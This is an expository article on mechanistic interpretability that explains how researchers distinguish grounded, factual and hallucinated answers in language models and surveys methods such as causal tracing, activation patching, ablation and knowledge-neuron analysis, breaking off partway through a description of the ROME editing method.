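# Locating the components that drive grounded and ungrounded answers in language models

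## Grounded, factual and hallucinated answers

A large language model is a program that continues a text, called the prompt, by repeatedly computing which word or piece of a word is likely to come next and adding it. Training stores a great deal of information about the world in the model's numerical weights. Researchers call what a model can produce from its weights alone its parametric knowledge, or memory for short. The prompt may also contain information, such as an article pasted above a question. An answer can therefore draw on the prompt, on memory, on both, or on nothing reliable, and its wording seldom shows which. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, try to identify the components that determine what an answer draws on.

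*A Glitch in the Matrix?* (Monea, Peyrard and colleagues, 2023) defines a grounded answer as one logically consistent with the information in the prompt, and a factual answer as one that completes a true statement about the world. In an example from the paper, a paragraph in the prompt implies that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and the prompt then asks where the tower stands. "Rome" is grounded but not factual, "Paris" is factual but ungrounded, and "Naples" is neither. Both definitions compare the answer with something outside the model, so they don't explain how the model arrived at it.

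If the prompt contains an accurate paragraph about Paris and the same question, the answer "Paris" could come from the paragraph, from memory or from a mixture of the two, and the answer alone can't show which. With the false paragraph, the text and the model's memory lead to different answers. This is why experimenters write counterfactual texts, as Monea and colleagues did for their dataset Fakepedia. Researchers call such a clash between text and memory a knowledge conflict. The model must be able to recall "Paris" without the text, or there is no conflict. It must also hardly ever answer "Rome" without the text, because otherwise that answer might come from faulty memory.

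Even then, answering "Rome" is good evidence that the text influenced the model, but failing to answer "Rome" is much weaker evidence of recall. Monea and colleagues count both "Paris" and "Naples" as ungrounded, so a group of ungrounded answers can include mistakes that don't come from a stored fact.

Memory is hard to observe in a pure state anyway. *DisentQA* (2022) reports on models trained to give an answer from their parameters whatever text came with the question. If the training had worked perfectly, the quality of that answer would have stayed the same across texts. It did not: a random text made it slightly worse than an empty one, and a true text made it much better. (The last result is partly an artefact, since with true texts the training had taught the models to make the memory answer match the text's answer.)

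Using false texts also has a drawback, because most documents that people give to a model are roughly true. A model that rejects a text placing the Eiffel Tower outside Paris may be doing what its user would want. Monea and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate absurd falsehoods from plausible ones. It remains unclear how closely a model's processing of a strange paragraph resembles its processing of an ordinary one.

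### Three comparisons under one word

Besides comparing answers that follow a contradicting text with answers that ignore it, researchers have compared supported with unsupported responses to a retrieved document, and true with false answers to questions asked without a document. They call the failure in each of these settings "hallucination", although the failures are different.

When the text contradicts the model's memory, an answer fails if it departs from the text. Monea and colleagues avoid the word "hallucination" because the field has no agreed usage, though they note that their ungrounded answers fit an older definition, content unfaithful to the source provided. Under that definition, a factually correct answer can be a hallucination. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) give the example of a document which states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. They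 count the correct answer, "Paris", as a hallucination because it contradicts the document. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) has a similar case, in which the prompt dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model gives the correct year, 1998.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds passages relevant to a question in a collection and places them in the prompt, and the model writes a response from them. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) studies cases where the retrieved passages are accurate and relevant, and calls a response a RAG hallucination if it contradicts those passages or makes statements that they do not support. The paper distinguishes this from knowledge conflict, since a model can still give a good answer when a document conflicts with its memory. The responses it studies include summaries and longer texts, in which an otherwise faithful paragraph can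 contain one unsupported detail, while the Eiffel Tower experiments depend on a single word.

True but unsupported answers are also common in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial systems on questions their documents couldn't answer, where the proper response was to decline. The systems answered between 16.7% and 98.1% of the time. The one with the highest rate answered in 53 of 54 trials, and 33 of those answers were correct. An accuracy score would have counted those 33 as successes. The evidence is thin, since the test used only 18 such questions, each asked three times, and the authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells the system with the lowest rate. But the paper usefully distinguishes a factual hallucination, which is a wrong answer, from a grounding violation, which is an answer the documents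 don't support, whether or not it is correct.

When a model has no document to be faithful to, "hallucination" usually means a false answer, though this definition is contested. Bang and colleagues define hallucination as inconsistency with the training data, so a model trained up to September 2023 that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host is out of date but not hallucinating. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reserve the word for confident errors, excluding any response that admits doubt. Only 35% of the 91 papers they audited defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error.

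Kim and colleagues then split the confident errors by asking each question again with different wording, instructions or decoding settings. If any version yields the correct answer, the model had access to the fact and misapplied it. If none does, the fact is probably absent or out of reach, though one more rewording might still bring it out. These two kinds of error are different targets for anyone trying to locate where memory fails, and a plain count of false answers doesn't separate them.

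"Paris" is a hallucination when the prompt puts the tower in Rome, but it is the correct answer when the prompt contains only the question. A component that helps the model recall "Paris" would therefore seem to cause hallucination in one experiment and truth in the other, even though it does the same job in both. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) offers evidence of this kind for questions without a document. Internal values reflected whether a model was relying on its parametric knowledge, but not whether the result was true. Detectors worked best on false answers that were detached from the question and did poorly on those that came from the same recall process as correct answers.

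Results on whole models also suggest that using a document well and remembering well are separate abilities. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested both. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9 for staying within a supplied document and 30.7 for recall without one, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2 and 57.1. The gap between one model's two scores means little because the tests differ in difficulty and format, but those differences less easily explain why Gemini did better on the first test and o3 did better on the second.

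Internal signals do not reliably transfer, even between datasets of the same general type. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that detection settings tuned on RAGTruth, a collection of annotated RAG responses, performed at chance on another collection, Dolly. Other signals have transferred better, as a later example will show, but a component found in one setting still needs to be tested in another before anyone assigns it a role there.

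### The parts of a transformer

The components in question belong to the transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and one feed-forward layer (papers also write MLP or FFN), and at any one token position the arithmetic is

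h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l).

Here l is the number of the layer, and h(l−1) is the vector that arrives from the layer below. The term a(l) is the combined contribution of the attention heads, m(l) is the contribution of the feed-forward layer, and h(l) is the vector that goes on to the next layer. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step called normalisation.) The two contributions have different inputs:

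- An attention head takes in the vectors at the current position and at all earlier positions, and moves information from them to the current one.
- The feed-forward layer takes in only the vector at its own position, after the heads of the same layer have added their part. That is, it computes m(l) from h(l−1) + a(l).

Nothing in the formula overwrites the old vector; every component adds to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Written out over all L layers, the last vector is the initial one plus every contribution along the way:

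h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(L) + m(L).

The model converts the final vector at the last position into a probability for each possible next token. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. A researcher can therefore alter one term of the sum and trace the effects. The sum has many terms. Llama2-7B, a small open model that both Monea and colleagues and Sun and colleagues examined, has 32 layers and 1,024 attention heads.

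In the prompt with the false paragraph, which ends in "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the word "Rome" appears many tokens before the end. Since a feed-forward layer works on one position at a time, only attention heads can bring information about Rome forward to the position where the model produces its answer. This does not by itself show that heads handle the text and feed-forward layers handle memory.

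The architecture does not imply that attention heads only copy from the text and feed-forward layers only recall from the weights. Heads also carry forward whatever earlier layers have computed at the tokens of "Eiffel Tower", which may include "Paris", recalled from the weights. A feed-forward layer near the top receives a vector to which heads may already have added "Rome", so its output can depend on the text. Experiments are needed to show whether trained models divide the work this way, and how strict that division is.

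### Predicting, causing and storing

Those experiments support claims of different strengths about a component, and papers sometimes conflate them. The weakest claim is that the component's activity predicts what kind of answer the model will give. A stronger claim is that changing the activity changes the answer. The strongest of the three is that the component stores the knowledge the answer uses.

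Evidence for prediction often comes from a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to guess a property, such as whether an answer is grounded, from a model's internal values. *Grounding Probes* (2026) shows that a probe can succeed without identifying a cause. Its probe used the internal values of a second model, which took the finished responses as input, and reached an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) The probe also worked on question answering from another dataset, with an AUROC of 0.837 to 0.943, but did less well on dialogue and summaries. The signal it detected cannot have caused the responses, because they existed before the second model processed them.

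A probe on the model that does the writing faces a milder version of the problem, because it shows that information is present in the vector, but later layers may not use it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews attempts to check whether they do. In one, researchers used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust a language model's internal values, and the model improved on sentences designed to test agreement, which suggests that it did use the information. Another group removed the features that probes had found, compared the effect on the model's own task, and concluded that probes do not always identify features the model uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions should then confirm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also urges caution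 about what to conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

To support a causal claim, a researcher has to change the model's components and observe the effect. Sun and colleagues began with correlations between hallucination and the activity of particular heads and feed-forward layers. They then disturbed those components to see whether the model's predictions shifted more than when they disturbed others. This comparison is essential because damaging almost any part of a network badly enough will change its output, so we learn very little about grounding from a change alone.

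A successful intervention on a component is not enough to show that the component stores a fact. If suppressing a feed-forward layer turns "Paris" into "Rome", the layer may hold the fact, or it may amplify a "Paris" that earlier components had already written into the residual stream. To tell these apart, a researcher has to show that the information was missing from the vector the layer received and present in what the layer added. Much of the work on grounding skips this step. Sun and colleagues rely on earlier research that describes feed-forward layers as key-value stores of facts, and so they treat the change such a layer makes to the model's predicted next word as a measure of parametric knowledge. The measure is reasonable if that research is right, but if it is only partly right, a high score may sometimes reflect a layer processing what the attention heads had just brought in from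 the document.

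## How interventions measure what a component does

The best-known procedure for testing whether a component causes an answer is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to find the internal values that matter when a model recalls a fact. It takes three runs of the same model. With the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", they go as follows:

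1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researcher saves all the internal values and notes the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer, and leaves the other words alone. The model has lost most of the information about which building the prompt names, so "Seattle" becomes less likely.
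3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but at one layer and one token position the researcher overwrites the corrupted value with the one from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

Repeating the third run for each layer and position gives a grid of probabilities. Two differences matter:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

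The normalised indirect effect is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, or the fraction of the lost probability that restoring a value recovers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) plots the Space Needle example, in which noise reduces the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring some value raised the probability to 0.47 (an invented number), the indirect effect would be 0.47 − 0.001 = 0.469, and the normalised effect would be 0.469 / 0.922, or about 51%.

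The normalised form makes prompts easier to compare, because noise lowers the probability of the right answer much more for some prompts than for others. Over the 1,000 facts that Meng and colleagues traced, the average probability fell from 27.0% to 8.47%. An indirect effect of 0.09 would be about half of that average drop, but only a tenth of the drop in the Space Needle example.

A large indirect effect means that the restored value carried enough information to bring the answer back, but the component at that location may not have produced that information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the model computed the saved value from clean values in every layer below, so restoring it also brings in the results of those layers' computations. In the extreme case, restoring the last vector at the last position brings the answer back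 completely, wherever the fact came from. For the same reason, the normalised effects at different locations do not add up to 100%. They are also a poor guide to where to edit a model's weights, since Hase and colleagues found them almost unrelated to the success of edits.

In a variant of this method, Meng and colleagues restored a vector but held the feed-forward outputs at the same position at their corrupted values. If the indirect effect shrinks, the restored vector was acting through those feed-forward layers, and if the effect persists, the information reached the output another way.

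### Other interventions

Causal tracing is a special case of activation patching, in which a value from one run replaces the corresponding value in another. Researchers also use several simpler interventions:

- Ablation replaces a component's output with something uninformative about the prompt: zeros, the component's average output over a dataset, or its output on an unrelated text (known as resample ablation).
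- Scaling multiplies a component's output by a number. Zero removes the output, one leaves it alone, and anything larger strengthens it.
- Attention blocking sets the weight that heads give to chosen earlier positions to zero. It can, for example, stop the final position from reading the tokens of a retrieved document. Information from the document may still get there by way of the tokens in between, such as the words of the question, unless the researcher blocks those routes too.

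All three can be used with a single prompt. Patching between two prompts is more selective, because the researcher chooses how they differ. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in values from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that process the landmark, and patching in values from the Italian version of the prompt locates those that carry the language. The method does not detect components that respond the same way to both prompts, however important they are. For example, if one false paragraph puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome and another puts it in Madrid, patching between them should locate the components that carry the city named in the text. It would miss a component that responds only to the presence of a paragraph.

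The direction of a patch also determines what it tests. Copying a clean value into a corrupted run, as causal tracing does, tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether the clean value was necessary to keep it. Ablation, attention blocking and scaling an output down also test necessity. Scaling an output up shows only that more of it can influence the answer, possibly at a strength that never occurs in normal use.

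Heimersheim and Nanda use two simple circuits to explain why a component can be sufficient for an answer but not necessary, or necessary but not sufficient. Suppose two heads each copy "Rome" from the paragraph, and either is enough to produce the answer. Removing one changes nothing, so a test of necessity misses both, but restoring either in a corrupted run brings "Rome" back. Now suppose that recalling "Paris" requires one component to identify the tower and another to register that the question is about a city. Removing either breaks the answer, but restoring only one has no effect. A study that only removes components, or only restores them, can therefore miss some that matter, and researchers seldom know in advance which kind of circuit they have.

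A feed-forward layer may either supply "Paris" or amplify a "Paris" already present in the residual stream. Ordinary patching doesn't separate these cases, because a patch affects everything downstream. Path patching changes only what one component passes to one other component. If an early head writes "Paris" and a later layer only boosts it, Heimersheim and Nanda would expect a direct connection from the head to the output. There is no such connection if the head affects the answer only through the later layer.

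### Readouts that change nothing

Some methods only read a model's internal values. The logit lens applies the model's own final step to a vector from an earlier layer:

p(l) = softmax(W · norm(h(l)))

Here h(l) is the residual stream after layer l, norm is the model's final normalisation, and W is the matrix that turns a vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) applied the lens to Llama-3.1-70B as it continued a French sentence about a boat. For nouns such as "eau" and "lac", the lens decoded intermediate vectors to the English words before the model produced the French ones. The tokens decoded from early layers were harder to interpret.

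A researcher can also apply the lens to what one component adds, instead of the whole running sum. The result approximates the component's direct effect, which is how much it raises or lowers the answer's score while everything after it stays fixed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, contrast this with the total effect of ablating the component, which includes every change that follows in later layers. (Their total effect concerns one component. The total effect in causal tracing is the damage done by corrupting the subject.)

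The logit lens can miss information that later layers will use. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, compared it with patching on multiple-choice questions. They used two versions of each question, with a different letter for the correct option, and moved the vector at the final position from one version to the other. In Olmo 7B Instruct, this changed the model's choice at layer 24, but the logit lens showed the largest increases for the chosen letter at layers 26 and 29. The researchers suggest that information may need a couple of layers of processing before it shows up as a higher score for a word. So when the lens shows no answer at some layer, that is poor evidence that the model hasn't yet settled on one.

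A probe doesn't depend on the model's output vocabulary, so it can detect properties that correspond to no single word. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and converts it to a probability. Because a vector has thousands of entries, some combination of them may match the training labels by accident. Testing on new prompts is the minimum check. Fitting the same probe to shuffled labels shows how well it can do when the labels are unrelated to the vectors.

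### The corruption, the metric and the window

The way an intervention corrupts the input can by itself change where an effect seems to lie. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer model that the original work focused on. They replaced the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", instead of adding noise. Restoring feed-forward layers at the last subject token produced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but a barely visible one with replacement. Across the settings they tried, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

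Their explanation is that noise not only hides the subject but also gives the model vectors unlike any it met in training, which may disrupt other parts of the model. They looked for this in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". On intact prompts, the attention heads that copy the name gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. When they added noise to the second "John", these heads split their attention almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). When they instead replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads kept their usual pattern, but "John" now got the larger share. Restoring an earlier group of heads fully reversed the effect of the replacement on the answer, but only about half the effect of the noise.

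Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and noise does not always exaggerate the peak, since replacement gave a sharper one on some arithmetic problems. Meng and colleagues had also tried other noise distributions and noise on the token after the subject, and found much the same pattern. But all of those variants used noise, so they don't address the result with replacement names.

The amount of noise also matters. When Meng and colleagues reduced it from three times the spread of the token vectors to one times the spread, the total effect became too small to compare other effects against. Models also differ in the probability they give an answer before any noise is added. Schut and colleagues, who traced facts in several languages, made sure that the answer's probability after corruption always fell below a set threshold. A sound study uses replacement names where suitable ones exist,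 tries several noise levels where they don't, and reports the answer's probability after corruption in both cases.

The choice of metric can change the result even when the runs are identical. Many papers report the change in the answer's probability. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, which is the right answer's score minus that of a chosen alternative, such as "Paris" minus "Rome". In their tests on GPT-2 XL, they summed the effects of feed-forward layers at the last subject token, then did the same for the middle subject tokens. The table gives the ratio of the two sums.

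| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement name | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token has a much larger effect than the middle tokens when the effect is measured by probability. When it is measured by logit difference, the last subject token has only a slightly larger effect if the intervention uses replacement names, and a smaller effect than the middle tokens if it uses noise.

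Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against an answer, because probability cannot fall below zero. In the John and Mary task, corruption left the right name with an average probability of 0.03, so no component could lower that average by more than 0.03. As a result, one head known to suppress the right name was detected using the logit difference but not using probability. Such components matter in a knowledge conflict, where one part of the model may suppress the answer that another part promotes.

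The logit difference can also miss effects. It cancels out anything that raises the logits of all city names equally, which is usually an advantage, but it covers only the chosen pair of words. If a patch makes "Naples" the most likely word, the difference between "Paris" and "Rome" may hardly change. Using logits and probabilities together, as Wiegreffe and colleagues do, mostly solves this problem. In conflict experiments, researchers should also report the two answers' scores separately, since "Paris" can overtake "Rome" either because the score for "Paris" rose or because the score for "Rome" fell.

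Finally, the measured effect depends on how many layers are restored at once. Meng and colleagues found that restoring the output of one feed-forward layer usually had a negligible effect, so they restored ten at a time. The Space Needle figure also uses windows of ten, while Hase and colleagues use five for most of their analysis. In a ten-layer plot, a peak "at layer 17" shows the effect of restoring layers 13 to 22 together, about a fifth of the layers in GPT-2 XL.

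Zhang and Nanda found that restoring a window of layers together had a larger effect than the sum of the single-layer effects. The two would be equal if each layer contributed separately. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the sums. They suggest that restoring a block of layers may keep corrupted information from re-entering within it, or that the layers may together carry out a step that none of them can do alone. They recommend patching single layers first and using windows only where the individual effects are small. Plotting the sum beside the joint effect would show how much of a peak depends on grouping the layers. A windowed result supports a claim about a range of layers, but it can't show that a fact is stored in any one of them.

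### Compensation by later layers

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, ablating a layer lowered the answer's score by less than the layer had been directly adding to it. They gave 1,209 factual prompts to a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts. For an important layer, we might expect the score to fall by at least as much as the layer's direct effect, because later components also miss its output.

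Later layers compensated for part of the loss. In one example, after the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more. Many late feed-forward layers normally lower the score of the model's top word, and they lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that word was ablated. These effects were strongest for ablations in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost score. Ablating a layer there would therefore measure less than a third of its contribution in the intact model.

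Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same phenomenon in single heads and on ordinary text. They measure it as

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the right word's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the compensation is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Compensation appeared in several model families, but it was usually partial and very uneven. For the same head, it varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

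Some of this compensation can come from normalisation rather than a backup component. Before the model computes its output, the normalisation step divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the other contributions are larger after the division. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this may account for 30% of the compensation.

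An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that a component has no role. If the answer remains "Rome" after a researcher removes a head that copies from the document, another copying head may be contributing more. Researchers can check for this by measuring the direct effects of later components before and after the ablation, or by removing the suspected backups along with the original head. Holding the normalisation factor at its original value removes the part of the compensation that comes from normalisation. Restoring the head's clean output in a corrupted run also helps, because this tests sufficiency and can detect a component that has a substitute. Compensation is usually incomplete, so ablation often still reveals important components but understates their effects.

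### Values outside the normal range

Every intervention described so far can give later layers an input that no prompt would produce. The risk is greatest with zero ablation, because zero may not be a neutral value for a component. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, classes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction and suggests it when the researcher has no contrasting pair of prompts. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing one head reduced the normalisation factor on every token tested, while replacing the head's output with output from another text reduced it on about 91% of them. They also found that zeroing a head that supported the right word sometimes raised that word's score.

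Patching in values from real prompts can still put a model in a state it never produces on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric argument for this. Suppose the values of two neurons, plotted as a point, always lie within a distance r of the origin. One prompt gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Combining the first neuron's value from the first prompt with the second neuron's value from the second prompt gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the origin. The model never produces this pair, even though each value occurs naturally on its own. The argument applies directly to work that patches single neurons.

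Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods moved internal vectors from their natural distribution, and all three moved them further than natural variation would explain. They stress that this alone doesn't make a method invalid, because the shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. It can mislead when the unusual vector activates a pathway that normal prompts do not. They built examples of this in small artificial networks, where the output matched the researcher's hypothesis but came from a pathway not normally used. They also discuss scaling, and mention published experiments that multiplied feature values by as much as 15.

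One proposal for methods that learn which directions to patch is an extra training term that keeps the altered vectors close to natural ones. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, it reduced the divergence between the two without loss of accuracy. Plain ablation and scaling have no training step, so they cannot use such a term. Researchers using them can instead compare the altered vectors with natural ones, and try several scaling factors to see whether the effect already appears at modest values. It is also worth checking the generated text, as Schut and colleagues did for stuttering after adding steering vectors, because researchers can learn little about a component from a model that has begun to repeat itself.

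### Comparison with random components

Even if a researcher avoids all these problems and finds that ablating 20 selected heads lowers the probability of "Rome", the result still needs a comparison with other components, like the one Sun and colleagues made. These components are usually chosen at random, but they should come from the same layers as the selected ones, because layers differ in how much they affect the output. In GPT-2, for instance, the first feed-forward layer has a strong influence whatever the task, as Zhang and Nanda note, so components near the bottom of a model can look important in almost any experiment. The number of components and the size of the change should also match, since heads with small outputs will seem unimportant if the intervention simply removes them.

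Some components can also pass a selection threshold by chance. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected if its effect lies two standard deviations from the average over all heads. If the effects were pure chance and followed a bell curve, about 5% of heads would still pass, or roughly 47 of the 1,024 in Llama2-7B. A researcher should therefore choose components on one set of prompts and test them on another. Running the intervention on unrelated text also helps. If the model gets worse on that text too, the ablation has probably caused general damage, and the fall in "Rome" is weak evidence of how the model uses a document.

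## Feed-forward layers as stores of facts

Much of the work on grounding, including that of Sun and colleagues, starts from the view that feed-forward layers store facts. This view combines several claims, some with more evidence than others. The oldest is about the layer's arithmetic, which *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) described as a kind of lookup.

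### Keys, values and text patterns

A feed-forward layer consists of two matrices, K and V, with a simple function f between them. Without constant terms, it computes

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the vector that enters the layer. In the model Geva and colleagues studied, f is the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

The lookup appears when we take the matrices one row at a time. Call row i of K a key, k(i), and row i of V a value, v(i). Multiplying x by Kᵀ gives one number per key, the dot product x · k(i), which grows as x points more in the direction of that key. Applying f gives a coefficient for each key:

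m(i) = ReLU(x · k(i))

Multiplying these coefficients by V then adds up the rows of V, each weighted by its own coefficient:

FF(x) = m(1)·v(1) + m(2)·v(2) + … = Σ m(i)·v(i)

A feed-forward layer's output is a sum of values, each weighted by how well the input matches its key. If a layer had three keys with coefficients 0.2, 0 and 1.5, it would add 0.2·v(1) + 1.5·v(3) to the residual stream. Most papers call each key-value pair a neuron and its coefficient the neuron's activation. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the same sum for any function f and includes the constants, one of which is a vector that the layer adds regardless of the input.

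This formula holds for any network of the same shape, even one with random weights, so it isn't evidence that a trained model stores anything in particular in its values. To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each layer, and sampled ten keys per layer. For each key, they retrieved the 25 training passages that gave it the highest coefficients and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 keys. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly shallow, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, they were more often topics, such as television shows.

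The researchers then turned each value into a ranking of output words, much as the logit lens does. They checked whether the top-ranked word was the next word in the passage that best matched the key. This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10. In the upper layers, the rate rose to 3.5% of neurons, compared with the 0.0004% expected by chance. One of the clearer cases was a neuron in layer 15 whose value promoted "each", which was the next word in 68% of the 50 passages that activated the neuron most.

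A neuron that promotes "each" after a certain kind of phrase stores information, but not a fact like the location of the Eiffel Tower. None of these tests involved prompting the model for a fact or changing a neuron to see the effect. Single neurons also seldom determined what a layer promoted. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any neuron in that layer.

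A feed-forward layer also rarely replaced the model's running prediction with its own. When the top word changed at a layer, it usually changed to a word that neither the incoming vector nor the layer's output had ranked first. Geva and colleagues suggest that the layer may work by vetoing the current top word. If so, a large change in the prediction at a feed-forward layer could come from demoting one candidate without retrieving any fact, which would make the size of the change an unreliable measure of parametric knowledge.

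### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for facts directly. They worked with BERT, an early model that fills in a missing word, and gave it sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. Let P(w) be the probability of the right answer when one neuron at the blank has activation w, and let a be that neuron's normal activation. Its score is

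score = a · ∫ P′(αa) dα, for α from 0 to 1

The researchers approximated the integral in 20 steps. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the exact integral equals P(a) − P(0), the drop in probability when that neuron alone is set to zero.

A neuron that scores well on one sentence might respond only to that sentence's wording. Dai and colleagues therefore used an average of about nine versions of each sentence and kept the neurons that scored well on most of them. They ended up with about four "knowledge neurons" per fact, which reflects their choice to adjust the threshold for each relation until the average was between two and five.

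Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The same interventions on neurons chosen only for their high activation changed it by less than 2%. Some of this difference is expected, because the score had already selected neurons whose removal lowers the probability. The model also kept about 71% of the original probability without its knowledge neurons, so much of the support for the answer came from elsewhere.

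*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) objects that such neurons may carry patterns of expression and not facts. The results of Dai and colleagues do not rule this out. Every version of the Irish sentence is about a capital and has "Dublin" as its answer, so the filtering would keep a neuron that responds to talk of capitals or one that just promotes the word "Dublin". Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared only 0.09.

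Their test on sentences from the web has the same ambiguity. Knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and close to zero on texts that mentioned only the subject. However, the blank covered the answer in the first group and a random word in the second, so the neurons may have been responding to a blank that should be filled with "Dublin". Among the sentences that named both Ireland and Dublin, the neurons activated most on those that called Dublin the capital and least on those that described it as a place to visit. Either a neuron for the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital or a neuron for capitals in general would behave this way. Sentences about the capitals of other countries would help distinguish the two, but none of the study's comparison groups isolated them.

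Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing the value vectors of about four neurons:

new v = v − e(old answer) + 8 · e(new answer)

Here e is the vector that represents a word at the model's input. Editing these neurons made the new answer the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases, while editing random neurons never did. This is good evidence that the neurons influence the answer. It is weaker evidence that they held the old fact, because the edit inserts the new word directly into what the neuron adds to the residual stream. For the edit to work, the neuron only has to be active at the blank and able to affect the output.

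### Tracing to the last subject token

Most of the knowledge neurons lay in BERT's top layers, at the blank, but causal tracing pointed to an earlier part of the computation. Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL and found two places where restoring a value recovered much of the answer's probability. These were, unsurprisingly, the last layers at the final position, and also the middle layers at the last subject token. Restoring that token's residual stream at layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half of the 18.6 points lost to the noise.

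Restoring only the feed-forward outputs at the last subject token produced a peak average indirect effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 points for restoring only the attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the final position.

With the feed-forward outputs at the last subject token held at their corrupted values, restoring the residual stream at a low layer had little effect, while restoring it at a higher layer worked almost as well as before. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values did not produce this pattern. So the low layers seem to carry information that is of little use for the answer until the middle feed-forward layers have processed it.

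From this they proposed that each middle feed-forward layer takes in a vector identifying the subject and adds stored properties of that subject. The properties accumulate from layer to layer, and attention heads in higher layers copy them to the final position. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any given fact.

The ten-layer windows and the noise may both have inflated the feed-forward peak, as explained earlier. A large effect also doesn't prove that a layer stores the fact. Tracing would show a large effect for a layer that stores the location of the Space Needle, but also for one that recognises the two words as the name of a single building so that later layers can find the location.

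To test storage more directly, Meng and colleagues edited the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of one feed-forward layer, here written W, as a table linking keys to values. A key in this sense is the whole list of activations in the layer, unlike in the account of Geva and colleagues, where each neuron has its own. Changing a fact takes three steps:

1. Average the layer's activations at the last subject token over a set of texts that end in the subject's name. This gives the key k*.
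2. Search for an output vector v* that makes the model give the new answer while hardly changing how it continues a phrase such as "Space Needle is a".
3. Change the weights so that the key k* now produces v*:

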